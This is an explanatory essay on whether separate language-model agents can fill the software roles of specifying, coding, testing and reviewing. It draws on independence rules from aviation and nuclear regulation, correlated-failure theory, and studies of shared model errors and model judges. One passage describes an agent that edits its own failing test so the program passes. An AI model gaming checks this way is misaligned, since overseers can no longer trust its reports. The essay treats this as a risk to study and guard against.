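# Whether separate language-model agents can replace people in specifying, coding, testing and reviewing software

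## The four roles and what it means for agents to be independent

Software engineering is the work of producing a program that does what somebody wants. Most teams split this work into four roles: specification (writing down what the program must do), coding, testing (running the program to look for wrong behaviour) and review (reading the code). Different people usually hold these roles, so when one person makes a mistake, the others have a chance to catch it before it reaches a user.

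Large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now attempt all four roles. Tang and Runkler (2026), in *LLM-Based Agentic Systems for Software Engineering*, review systems that assign requirements, coding, code review and testing to separate agents. One of these, CodeAgent, simulates a review meeting among six characters, including a chief executive, a coder and a reviewer. Tang and Runkler list as one advantage of such systems that each agent brings "a unique perspective". If so, a team of agents might replace a team of people without letting more defects through. But the agents' perspectives may not be unique if all six characters are the same model with different job titles.

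### One function through four roles

A shop wants its till to decide whether a customer may return an item. The owner explains the policy: customers get thirty days.

Specification turns what people want into a statement exact enough to build from. Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, describe this work as establishing what the software should do and the constraints it must satisfy. This is the stage for catching contradictory wishes and cases nobody has thought about. Suppose the shop's specifier writes, "A customer may return an item within 30 days of purchase," and a customer who bought a kettle on 1 March brings it back on 31 March, exactly 30 days later. The owner means to accept it, but the sentence could be read either way.

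The coder turns the specification into a program. Here the coder writes a function, a named piece of program that takes inputs and returns a result. It counts the days between the two dates and returns "yes" when `days < 30`. Coding also checks the specification, because the coder has to choose between `< 30` and `<= 30`. A careful coder would ask the owner which is meant, but this one doesn't. Engineers call the wrong comparison a fault and the wrong answer on 31 March a failure. On every other date the program gives the right answer, so nobody notices the fault.

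A tester receives the specification and the program, and produces test cases and results that should show where the program departs from the specification. Each test needs an input and a test oracle, which is whatever determines whether the output is right. The oracle has to come from the specification. In Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*, an interview about aviation software, Romanski warns that tests generated from the code risk checking what the code does instead of what it should do. A tester who worked from the shop's code would find `< 30` and record a refusal on day 30 as the expected answer. A tester who works from the specification and takes "within 30 days" to include day 30 gets a failing test, and the team goes back to the owner. The tests pass if the tester interprets the phrase as the coder did, or tries only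 day 10 and day 45.

A reviewer reads the code, the tests and the specification, then either approves the code or lists objections. Reviewers look for problems the tests missed, such as a security hole, an unhandled case, or a test with the wrong expected answer. The shop's reviewer compares `days < 30` with "within 30 days", concludes that they match, and approves the code.

The customer with the kettle is turned away because three people in a row interpreted one imprecise sentence the same way. The National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993) distinguishes verification, which establishes that software corresponds to its specification, from validation, which establishes that it meets the goals people have for it. Testers and reviewers who never speak to the owner can only verify, and they find no error because the return function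 matches the specification as they interpret it.

### Why the checker is somebody else

The person who wrote the function is unlikely to find this fault, because they would write the test from the same misunderstanding. Where software can kill people, separating the author from the checker is a formal requirement.

American nuclear regulation has a general rule of this kind for power plant design. *Design Control*, by Lara, Tifft and colleagues, reprints it for inspectors of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The people who check a design must be "individuals or groups other than those who performed the original design", though they may work for the same organisation. For software in a plant's safety systems, the NRC's *Verification, Validation, Reviews, and Audits for Digital Computer Software* endorses, with some exceptions, the 2004 edition of IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for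 verification and validation.

Aviation regulators use a document called DO-178C. *Safety Assurance Through Independent Verification*, a white paper from LDRA, which sells testing tools, summarises the requirements in DO-178C and its official commentary. For software whose failure would be catastrophic or hazardous, someone other than the developer must carry out certain verification tasks. In particular, whoever writes the source code may not write the tests for the low-level requirements, the detailed ones closest to the code, but may still write tests for the high-level requirements. LDRA says this is meant to prevent a single misinterpretation, like the one in the kettle example, from affecting both design and verification. A companion document, DO-330, covers software tools. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1041 Independence Meaning for DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-0 Objective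 5* (2024) explains one of its clauses similarly, saying that for the more demanding classes of tool, whoever writes the test cases "should not be the same person(s) who developed the tool".

Neither the nuclear rule nor, according to LDRA, DO-178C requires a separate company, but stricter arrangements exist. The National Research Council describes three kinds of independence that a checking team can have. Technical independence means that its members took no part in development and form their own understanding of the problem, using their own tools where practical. Managerial independence means that they choose what to examine and how. Financial independence means that the developers do not control their budget. The Council considered the team's fresh viewpoint critical for finding subtle errors that developers' own tests and reviews miss. However, the Air Force told the Council that the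 further a checking team was from the developers, the longer its findings took to arrive.

All these rules define independence in terms of different people and organisations. This relies on a different person interpreting the sentence about thirty days somewhat differently, which is a reasonable assumption for people. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that the assumption fails for language models. Two organisations can meet the standard by being technically, managerially and financially independent of each other, yet share the same blind spots because they license the same model.

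### Models, instances and agents

A language model is a large set of numbers, called weights, fixed by training on a large amount of text and code. Given a piece of text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software that runs the model picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because of this random choice, called sampling, the same model can produce two different programs from the same request.

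An instance is one separately prompted run of a model. Its context is all the text available to it during the run, which consists of its instructions, any supplied documents and its own output so far. The model's weights do not change during the run, and information passes between instances only when a person or a program copies text from one to another. Giving an instance a job title such as "tester" only adds text to its context.

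An agent is an instance that can also use tools in a loop. It edits a file, runs the compiler or the tests, receives the result as text, and uses that to choose its next step. Ge and colleagues define an agent more abstractly, as an entity that acts towards a goal with a language model as its central decision-making component. Separating roles among agents therefore means starting several instances with different instructions and deciding which text and tools each one gets.

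### What two instances can share

Most obviously, agents can share weights. Suppose that a model, given the shop's sentence, writes `days < 30` in eight runs out of ten. Sampling makes single runs differ, but the odds come from the weights. A tester running on the same model has the same weights, so its tests will tend to require a refusal on day 30, even if it has no information about the coder.

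Using a different model removes the shared weights but leaves many other dependencies. Companies train their models on overlapping public code and documentation, so two models can have learned the same habits. Ghanem lists further dependencies: a common ancestor model, the vendor's later training, the surrounding tools and standing instructions, the method of checking, and the reference the checker compares the work against. Changing the vendor removes only some of these.

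Agents can also share an error through the specification. Even two instances with nothing else in common both start from "within 30 days of purchase". If the specifier had written "fewer than 30 days" by mistake, a perfect coder, tester and reviewer would deliver the wrong program. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on agents in hardware design, therefore treats independently written requirements as one ingredient of independence, along with separate authority over acceptance, varied methods of checking, and test material that the builder never sees, each of which guards against a different failure.

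Finally, instances can share each other's output. A tester whose context includes the coder's program, comments or explanation can adopt the coder's interpretation. The worst case is one agent doing both the coding and the testing. *Between Spark and Silicon* warns of an agent that repairs its own test until the program passes. In the shop example, such an agent would respond to a failing test for day 30 by changing the expected answer.

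Starting an agent in a fresh context removes only its exposure to the other instance's output. *Meta-Engineering Harnesses for AI-Native Software Production* (2026) describes a system in which one agent writes the program and another writes the tests from the same contract. The agents run in separate job queues and share no conversation, and the tester never sees the program. According to the paper, the two may still share blind spots if their models had similar training data or if the contract is incomplete. A reviewer can't be separated from the coder even this much, because it has to read the coder's output. The most engineers can do is withhold the coder's explanations.

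Testing with a fresh context does seem to help. In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 write three small services and tests for them. A second instance of the same model, with a fresh context, then wrote tests from the specification and added more after seeing the code. Sion and April ran both sets of tests against 46 seeded faults, which are small edits that break a correct program. Over five runs, the builder's tests caught an average of 85.1 per cent of the faults and the second instance's tests caught 95.4 per cent. The second instance did better on 11 faults, the builder did better on one, and they tied on 34. The difference came from behaviour that the builder had coded correctly but not tested.

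How much of the gain came from using a fresh instance is less clear. The second instance used about 126,000 more tokens per run and saw altered programs that its first tests had failed to catch, while the builder had no such second attempt. The study also can't show whether the second instance would share the builder's misreadings, because every program the builder wrote was correct.

### What would count as success

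Whether agents can fill the four roles depends on both whether each instance is good enough at its role and whether its errors differ enough from those of the others. For example, if the coder misreads "within 30 days", an excellent tester that misreads it the same way will miss the fault, and so will a tester whose errors are very different from the coder's but which never tries day 30.

Sion and April's results show that a more independent verifier can detect fewer faults. When they gave the verifier's job to GPT-5.5, a model from another company, detection fell to 85.1 per cent, and GPT-5.5 did no better than the second Claude instance on any of the 46 faults. They acknowledge that, with a single pair of models, it is impossible to tell whether the difference in origin had no benefit or GPT-5.5's tests were simply weaker.

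A checker can also fail by rejecting correct work. After correcting a bug in their own test software, Sion and April found that the second Claude instance's tests would still have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. Most of the tests that were really mistaken required behaviour that the specification left open. In the shop example, a tester that insisted on day 30 would have made a discovery, but only the owner could have confirmed it.

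Ghanem treats independence as a relation between two parties. A tester may be independent of one coder but not of another, and a person who looks at the machine's verdict before forming a view has lost some independence from the machine. Ghanem also suggests that agents built on the same model fail together across building, defending and attacking software, but labels this a hypothesis rather than a finding.

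Here, "without loss of reliability" means that no more defects reach users than if a competent human team had done the same work. The comparison is between whole teams, so an excellent tester may make up for a middling coder. The agents don't have to be perfectly independent, because people in human teams aren't either. Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs that people had written separately from the same specification, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The National Research Council saw a similar weakness in organisations. It judged that checkers from the developers' own company are vulnerable to errors of omission because they share the developers' environment and culture, and that checkers embedded in the development team risk approving its bad decisions without noticing. Four colleagues who have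 all heard "within 30 days" since childhood may well refuse the kettle too. If competent people would miss this fault one time in twenty, a team of agents that misses it equally often is no less reliable in this respect.

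## How correlation limits the value of redundancy

If the shop pays for extra instances of a model, it can use them in two ways. Several instances can each write a returns function from the same sentence, and the till can run all the functions and follow the majority. Engineers call this N-version programming, and they call each program a version. Alternatively, one instance can write the function and others can check it one after another, so that a fault reaches customers only if every checker misses it. A team that separates coding, testing and review uses checks in series like this.

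Some systems run two versions without a vote. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes a protection system for an industrial plant, in which two programs monitor the plant on separate equipment and either can shut it down alone. This is a 1-out-of-2 system, which fails only when both versions fail on the same input. The arithmetic is the same as for checks in series, because one alarm is enough. The shop's till can't work like this. If one function accepts the kettle and the other refuses it, the till has no way to determine which is right, so it needs a third function to break the tie.

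### The gain if failures were independent

Two versions of a program fail independently if one's failure on an input doesn't change the probability that the other fails on it. If two such versions each fail on 10 per cent of inputs, both fail on 10 per cent of 10 per cent, or 1 per cent. In general, if N independent versions each fail with probability p, they all fail on the same input with probability p^N.

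A majority vote fails whenever more than half of the versions fail, so its formula is a sum. For an odd number of versions N:

P(vote fails) = Σ C(N, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(N − k), for k from (N + 1)/2 to N

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the N versions fail. For three versions the sum is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, where the first term covers exactly two failures and the second covers three. With p = 0.1 that comes to 0.027 + 0.001, so the vote fails on 2.8 per cent of inputs. With five versions, the vote would fail on 0.86 per cent.

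The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, proved in 1785 that this improvement can continue until the majority is almost certain to be right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), his theorem applies to a group voting between two alternatives, one of which is correct. Every voter must have the same probability of being right, which must exceed one half, and the voters must be right or wrong independently of one another. The majority then becomes more reliable as the (odd) group grows, and its probability of being right approaches 1. This holds even if each voter is right only 51 per cent of the time, but at 49 per cent the majority's probability of being right approaches 0.

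Voters can make correlated errors even when they are kept apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that votes can have common causes, such as shared evidence, even when no voter influences another. Jurors who hear the same convincing liar will tend to err together even under a secret ballot. Agents that read the same ambiguous sentence in separate contexts will tend to err together too.

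### Why separately written programs fail together

The NASA report *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) worked out how large this effect is for programs. It treated writing a program as drawing one at random from all the programs that people might write to one specification. For each input x, let t(x) be the share of these programs that fail on x. Later writers call t the difficulty function.

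Take one input x and draw two programs separately. Each fails on x with probability t(x), and neither draw affects the other, so both fail with probability t(x)². Users supply many different inputs, some more often than others, so the next step is to average over inputs in proportion to how often they occur. Writing E for that average, a single version fails with probability E[t], and two versions both fail with probability E[t²]. The variance of t, which measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, is by definition E[t²] − (E[t])². Therefore:

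E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t)

The first term on the right is the probability that both versions would fail if their failures were independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input that actually occurs is equally difficult. So if difficulty varies at all, two versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even when neither developer copied from the other.

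Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin comes up tails with probability 0.4, and under another with probability 0.6. Somebody picks the condition at random and tosses both coins. Each comes up tails half the time, but both come up tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, rather than the 0.25 expected if the tosses were independent. Seeing one tail makes the second condition more likely, and so makes another tail more likely. In the same way, seeing one program fail suggests that the input is hard, and so makes another program's failure more likely.

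Drawing programs at random describes language models almost literally, though it is an odd description of human teams. Two instances of the same model with the same prompt make separate random choices from the same probabilities. Suppose, as before, that the model writes `days < 30` in eight runs out of ten, so that t is 0.8 for a return on day 30, and that t is zero for all other returns. If 1 per cent of returns happen on day 30, a single function fails on 0.8 per cent of returns, and two functions both fail on 0.64 per cent. If their failures were independent, both would fail on only 0.0064 per cent, a hundredth as many.

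Engineers can rarely measure t for human programmers, because many teams would have to write the same program. Having models write the programs is much cheaper. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) asked each of 14 models for up to 2,000 programs per specification, using three small specifications, and analysed the failures with Eckhardt and Lee's theory. They still needed a test oracle to decide which outputs were wrong.

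### What this does to a vote

Replacing p with t(x) in the majority formula and averaging over inputs gives the probability that a vote fails when difficulty varies. This can be very different from the independent case, even if each version is just as reliable. For example, if each version fails with probability 0.82 on a tenth of inputs and 0.02 on the rest, it fails on 10 per cent of inputs overall. A majority of three fails with probability 0.914 on the hard inputs and on about 9.25 per cent of all inputs, compared with 2.8 per cent if failures were independent.

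The table compares this case with three others. In every row a single version fails on 10 per cent of inputs. Column r gives the correlation between the failures of two versions, which is Var(t) divided by p(1 − p). It is 0 for independent failures and 1 for versions that always fail together.

| Chance of failure on each input | r | Three versions | Five versions | Endless versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
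| 0.10 on every input | 0 | 2.80% | 0.86% | 0% |
| 0.82 on 10% of inputs, 0.02 on the rest | 0.64 | 9.25% | 9.57% | 10% |
| 0.40 on 25% of inputs, 0 on the rest | 0.33 | 8.80% | 7.94% | 0% |
| 1 on 1/28 of inputs, 1/15 on the rest | 0.33 | 4.80% | 3.83% | 3.57% |

In the second row, five versions do worse than three, and an unlimited number do no better than one, because a vote amplifies whatever most versions do. Adding voters moves the failure rate towards zero where fewer than half of the possible programs fail, and towards one where more than half fail. For example, a single function would refuse the kettle customer's return with probability 0.8, and a vote of three would refuse it with probability 0.896.

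With infinitely many versions, a majority vote therefore fails on exactly the inputs that most programs get wrong, plus half of any that split the programs evenly. The same limit appears in a version of Condorcet's jury theorem described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which voters are independent only once the facts of the case are fixed. Larger juries still do better, provided that the evidence favours the truth in more cases than it misleads. But even an infinitely large jury is right only in the cases where the evidence favours the truth, plus half of those where it points neither way.

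It is hard to repair Condorcet's original theorem so that it gives certainty. Making the voters independent requires holding fixed everything that influences them in common, including any misleading evidence. But the theorem also requires each voter to be right more than half the time, and voters given misleading evidence usually aren't. Dietrich (2008) argues that no interpretation of the probabilities justifies both conditions at once.

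Eckhardt and Lee show that a vote fails less often on average than a single version if no input makes more than half of the possible programs fail. More generally, it is enough that inputs with difficulty well below one half outweigh those equally far above it. They had no data on real difficulty functions, so they tried one that they thought reasonable, in which all programs handle about 99 per cent of inputs correctly and a tenth of them fail on the hardest input. Five versions then cut the failure rate roughly a hundredfold, whereas five independent versions would have cut it more than a hundred-thousandfold. To fail on fewer than one input in a billion, the system would need 17 versions, compared with five if failures were independent.

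Eckhardt and Lee also count it as a failure when three versions give three different wrong answers, because they had flight control in mind, where there may be nobody to take over in time. But a system can detect such a disagreement, and where a person is available, as with a till and a shop manager, it could call for help. This doesn't work for a function that answers only "yes" or "no", because there is only one possible wrong answer and versions that fail on the same input always agree.

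### The effective number of voters

A common way to express what correlation costs is to ask how many independent opinions a group is worth. Suppose that N reviewers each estimate the probability that a change contains a fault, that their errors have the same variance s², and that any two of them have correlation r. The error of their average then has variance s²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. An average of M independent reviewers would have variance s²/M. Setting the two equal gives:

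M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

With a correlation of r = 0.2, five reviewers are worth 2.8 independent ones and a hundred are worth 4.8. As the number of reviewers N grows, the equivalent number of independent reviewers M approaches 1/r, so any number of reviewers with this correlation is worth less than five independent ones.

This formula describes averages and can mislead about votes. The last two rows of the table have the same single-version failure rate and the same r, so the formula gives both groups the same ceiling of three. But a vote among three versions fails on 8.8 per cent of inputs in one case and 4.8 per cent in the other, and adding versions without limit eliminates failures only in the first. The effect of voting depends on whether a version's probability of failing on the difficult inputs is above or below one half, which r does not show. Eckhardt and Lee likewise doubted that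 a single correlation coefficient could describe how versions fail together.

### Checks in series

For checks in series, t becomes the probability that a checker misses a particular defect. Suppose that 10 per cent of code changes are defective and that each checker misses 20 per cent of defects. One checker lets through a defect in 2 per cent of all changes. A second, independent checker would reduce this to 0.4 per cent, and a third to 0.08 per cent.

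Now suppose that a quarter of the defects are hard to see, and that a checker misses these with probability 0.74 and the rest with probability 0.02. Each checker still misses 20 per cent overall. Two checkers both miss 0.25 × 0.74² + 0.75 × 0.02² = 13.7 per cent of defects, so 1.37 per cent of changes get through with a defect. A third checker of the same kind only lowers this to 1.01 per cent, because the first two have already caught nearly every easy defect and the third misses 74 per cent of the hard ones that remain.

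This makes a second check that finds nothing hard to interpret, because the code may be sound or both checkers may miss the same defects. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) proves for fault detection what Eckhardt and Lee had proved for versions. Repeating a method finds fewer faults than independence predicts, unless every fault is equally hard for that method to find. The paper adds that engineers should trust a second round of the same testing less if the first round reveals few faults.

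Unlike adding a voter to a vote, adding a checker to a series of checks never lets more defects through. It does cause more good work to be rejected, since any one checker can block a change. If each checker wrongly rejects 10 per cent of sound changes, three independent checkers together reject 27 per cent. Sion and April had this problem in practice with their second Claude instance.

The team could instead reject a change only when at least two of the three checkers object. Wrong rejections would fall to 2.8 per cent. But if a quarter of defects are hard, as above, 2.09 per cent of all changes would get through with a defect, slightly more than with a single checker. This is because a hard defect that only one checker noticed would no longer be enough to reject the change.

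### Using different methods

So far every version or checker has come from the same process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to versions that come from different processes. For instance, one team might use a different programming language or a different way of testing. Each process has its own difficulty function, tA or tB, and a version from each fails on the same input with probability:

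E[tA · tB] = E[tA] · E[tB] + Cov(tA, tB)

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Because covariance, unlike variance, can be negative, two different processes can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose the defect example also has a checker B, which misses only 2 per cent of the defects that A finds hard, but 26 per cent of the others. B also misses 20 per cent overall, so on its own it is no better than A. But A and B together miss only 0.25 × 0.74 × 0.02 + 0.75 × 0.02 × 0.26 = 0.76 per cent of defects, compared with 4 per cent if their misses were independent. Only 0.076 per cent of changes get through with a defect. One A and one B together miss about a thirteenth as many defects as three As.

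People who read code and people who test it can miss different faults. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues used results from an experiment in which students looked for eight planted faults in each of two simulated railway signalling programs. After exclusions, 27 students had read the code and 36 had tested the programs. Readers missed 42.6 per cent of the faults on average and testers missed 48.3 per cent. One fault escaped 94 per cent of testers but only 15 per cent of readers, and another escaped 81 per cent of readers but only 28 per cent of testers.

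From these rates, they calculated that two rounds of code reading would miss 24.4 per cent of faults, two rounds of testing would miss 30.6 per cent, and one round of each would miss 18.9 per cent. If the two methods' misses had been independent, the mixed pair would have missed 20.6 per cent. The negative covariance behind this difference came entirely from one program. In the other program the covariance was slightly positive, but one round of each method still beat two rounds of either. The study had only 16 faults in all, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The figures for pairs also come from the model, because each student used only one method.

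Littlewood, Popov and colleagues also proved a more general result in favour of mixing methods. If two rounds of method A would be as effective as two rounds of method B, then one round of each is more effective than two rounds of either, unless each fault is exactly as hard to detect with A as with B. This holds even if the covariance isn't negative. It is a reason to use a different method for the second check rather than repeat the first.

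The result depends on the two methods being equally good. A very different checker may be so weak that using the stronger one twice would work better, as may have happened with GPT-5.5 in Sion and April's study. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini warn that engineers seldom have the detailed figures needed to weigh difference against quality. They also see no way to justify assuming negative covariance between versions in a real project.

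Using different methods can make a majority vote less reliable. Suppose three rare kinds of input each make up 1 per cent of the total. Method A always fails on the first and second kinds, B on the second and third, and C on the first and third, and all three handle everything else correctly. Each method alone therefore fails on 2 per cent of inputs, and so would a vote among three versions from method A. But a vote among A, B and C fails on 3 per cent, because two of the three fail on every rare input. The same three methods would let no error through if they were used as checks in series, because no input makes all of them fail.

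Differences between versions can also disappear as a project goes on. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes testing as a trade-off because it makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. For example, if engineers debug two versions with the same tests, they may remove the faults that distinguish them and leave both with the faults those tests can't detect.

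### What a rejection of independence shows

When Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that separately written programs fail independently, they convinced many engineers, particularly in the United States, that writing several versions was not worthwhile. But as Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out, Knight and Leveson also calculated that votes among three of their programs would have been, on average, about ten times as reliable as a single program. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) also firmly rejected independence for programs written by agents, but found that voting cut average failures by about two-thirds.

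Both can be true, because a statistical test measures how sure one can be that failures are correlated, not how much the correlation reduces the benefit of redundancy. Suppose two versions each fail on 1 per cent of a million test inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on about 100 of the same inputs, give or take 10. If the testers observe 200 joint failures, they can reject independence with near certainty. But a 1-out-of-2 system made from these versions fails on only 0.02 per cent of inputs, 50 times less often than either version alone. Almeida and colleagues use this ratio, the failure rate of single programs divided by that of pairs, as their measure of usefulness. For the correlated versions in the table's second row, the ratio would be only 1.5.

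The opposite mistake is to conclude that versions fail independently because a statistical test did not reject independence. Suppose two good versions each fail on 20 of the million inputs. If their failures were independent, the expected number of joint failures would be 0.0004. Even if the true rate were a hundred times higher, the expected number would be 0.04, and the testers would probably see none.

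If a test rejects independence, the versions' failure rates can't be multiplied to get the failure rate of the pair. Two versions that each fail once in a thousand uses can't be assumed to fail together once in a million, so someone has to measure the pair. Average results don't show whether redundancy will make a particular system more reliable. Some of Knight and Leveson's three-program voting systems were considerably less reliable than some of their single programs.

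A gain over one version also doesn't show that redundancy is the best use of the money. Popov and Strigini report in *Reliability of Diverse Systems* that opponents of using several versions argue that better engineering of a single version would achieve much the same, and that the two sides can't resolve this without agreeing on how to estimate the benefit. Agents make extra versions and checks cheaper, but the money might still be better spent on improving one version. The same question arose with Sion and April's second instance, which used more tokens than the builder.

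## How alike the errors of different models are

Littlewood and Miller showed that two processes are worth combining if the inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Two different language models may not form such a pair, so researchers compare their mistakes. Most have compared answers to examination questions instead of programs. Public leaderboards hold many models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions, and it is easy to see whether two answers match.

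### Measuring shared error

The rate at which two models give the same answer is a misleading measure of how alike their errors are, because accurate models often agree simply by both being right. Two independent models that each answer 90 per cent of questions correctly are both right on 81 per cent of them, while two that each answer half correctly are both right on only 25 per cent. The accurate pair agrees far more often, even though the models in both pairs err independently.

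One remedy is to count how often two models choose the same wrong answer on the questions that both get wrong. A question with k options has k − 1 wrong ones, so two models that chose among them at random would match with probability 1/(k − 1), which is one third for four options and one ninth for ten.

Agreement when both err measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, not how often they err on the same questions. Suppose two models each fail on 10 per cent of questions, independently of each other, and each question has one wrong answer that either model gives whenever it fails. Their agreement when both err is 100 per cent, although their failures are independent. For yes-or-no answers, such as those of the shop's returns function, it is always 100 per cent, and therefore uninformative, because there is only one possible wrong answer.

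Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use all the questions and subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. They call their measure CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the models have accuracies a₁ and a₂ and every question has k options, then:

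chance agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(k − 1)

The first term is the probability that two independent models are both right, and the second is the probability that they give the same wrong answer. For two models that are each 80 per cent accurate on questions with four options, chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 65.3 per cent. If they actually agree on 75 per cent of questions, κ is 0.28. A κ of 0 means that two models agree as often as independent models would, and a negative κ means they agree less often.

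In the full definition, a model's accuracy is the average probability it assigns to the right answer, and observed agreement is the probability that answers drawn from the two models match. This treats a model that splits 51 to 49 between two options as nearly identical to one that splits 49 to 51, but it also makes κ depend on the models' confidence. For example, two models might always favour the same one of two options and be right half the time. κ is then 0.04 if each gives its favourite a probability of 60 per cent, but 1 if each gives it 100 per cent, even though their first choices are the same in both cases.

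Adjusting for accuracy matters when combining models. *A Predictive Law of Weighted LLM Ensemble Lift* reports that the raw correlation between models' errors explained at most 9 per cent of the variation in the gain from combining them, on any of three datasets. An accuracy-adjusted version of the correlation explained 67 per cent on one of those datasets.

### Agreement on wrong answers across 349 models

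The largest comparison is *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025). They took models' answers from two leaderboards, HuggingFace's and Stanford University's HELM. They then used regression to estimate how much a shared developer, a shared network architecture and the models' accuracy each add to how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong.

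| | HuggingFace | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement expected from random wrong answers | 12.7% | 33.3% |
| Average agreement when both err | 42.3% | 60% |
| Added by a shared developer | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Added by a shared architecture | 7.6 points | no data |
| Added if both models are one standard deviation more accurate | 5.0 points | 13.6 points |

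Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5 per cent of pairs on HELM chose the same wrong answer more often than they would have by picking wrong answers at random. That baseline is easy to exceed, though, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers as equal.

Changing the developer made little difference. On HuggingFace, two otherwise average models from different developers and with different architectures gave the same answer on about 40 per cent of the questions they both got wrong. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found something similar among 15 more recent models from nine providers. On a mixture of tests, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.53 for models from the same provider and 0.46 for models from different providers. By the formula for averages,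 15 models with the overall mean correlation of 0.464 are worth about two independent ones. A team that buys its coder from one company and its reviewer from another can therefore expect only a modest reduction in shared errors.

Some pairs of models made much more similar errors than their published histories would suggest. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X v3, from the company Writer, were both wrong on about 22 per cent of the HELM questions and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

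Kim and colleagues also had 20 models score how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 employers chose applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used randomly chosen models, about 20 per cent got none, although some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. In a related simulation, employers recruited the best applicants when they all used recent models. These were more alike than randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

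### Models that mark other models' answers

A judge is a model that marks other models' answers. Kim and colleagues simulated judging by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated models that were more accurate.

Shared errors explain the overrating. Suppose a judge gets 20 questions out of 100 wrong, and a weaker model gets the same 20 wrong and ten more. If both give the same wrong answer on 12 of the 20, the judge marks those 12 as correct. The weaker model then scores 82 out of 100, though its true score is 70. If their errors were independent and each question had four options, the judge would give the weaker model about 58, because the judge would reject many right answers and accept few wrong ones.

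Goel and colleagues tested judging more directly by having nine models decide, without a reference answer, whether free-text answers from 39 models were correct. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71 per cent of the answers from a small model of its own family and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version, scoring 51 per cent to the small model's 41.

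The marks a model received correlated with its similarity to the judge, at 0.84 on average across the judges. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because better models deserve higher marks and also resemble good judges more. After controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues still found correlations of 0.35 to 0.65. Earlier researchers had shown that models favour their own output, and these results suggest that using a different model as judge only partly avoids the problem.

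### Whether better models err more alike

If models become more alike as they improve, better agents would also be less independent of one another, which would offset some of the gain in competence. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and measured κ between models from different developers within each group. κ rose with accuracy on both of their question sets. Better models may also be more confident, which alone can raise κ, but Goel and colleagues report the same trend with other measures of similarity.

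Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in how often two models agree when both err, a measure that uses only each model's first choice. It ignores how often joint errors happen, but their appendix also reports how often both models gave the same wrong answer among the questions that at least one got wrong. If two models each err independently on a share p of questions, both are wrong on p/(2 − p) of the questions that either gets wrong. This falls from 33 per cent when p is 0.5 to 5 per cent when p is 0.1, so the second measure should fall as models improve. In the regressions it rose by about 8 points on HELM and 2 points on HuggingFace when both models were one standard deviation more accurate.

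Mistakes in the answer keys could produce part of this trend. When a key is wrong, accurate models will tend to give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. Suppose 3 questions in 100 have a wrong key, and both models in a pair are marked wrong on all 3. Those questions would make up a tenth of the apparent joint errors for two weak models with 30 joint errors, but half for two strong models with only 6. None of these measures can distinguish a faulty key from a shared mistake.

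The models in both studies are more than a year old, and newer work does not settle the matter. Chen's averages pool strong and weak models, so they don't show how the similarity of errors changes with accuracy. Examination results also may not carry over to software, where stronger models' programs have been found to fail less alike.

### Forecasts and the shared outcome

Spiro (2026) reports a much higher figure in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events. The events came from the forecasting website Metaculus, and their outcomes were already known. A forecast's error is the probability given minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and the average across the three pairs of models was 0.771.

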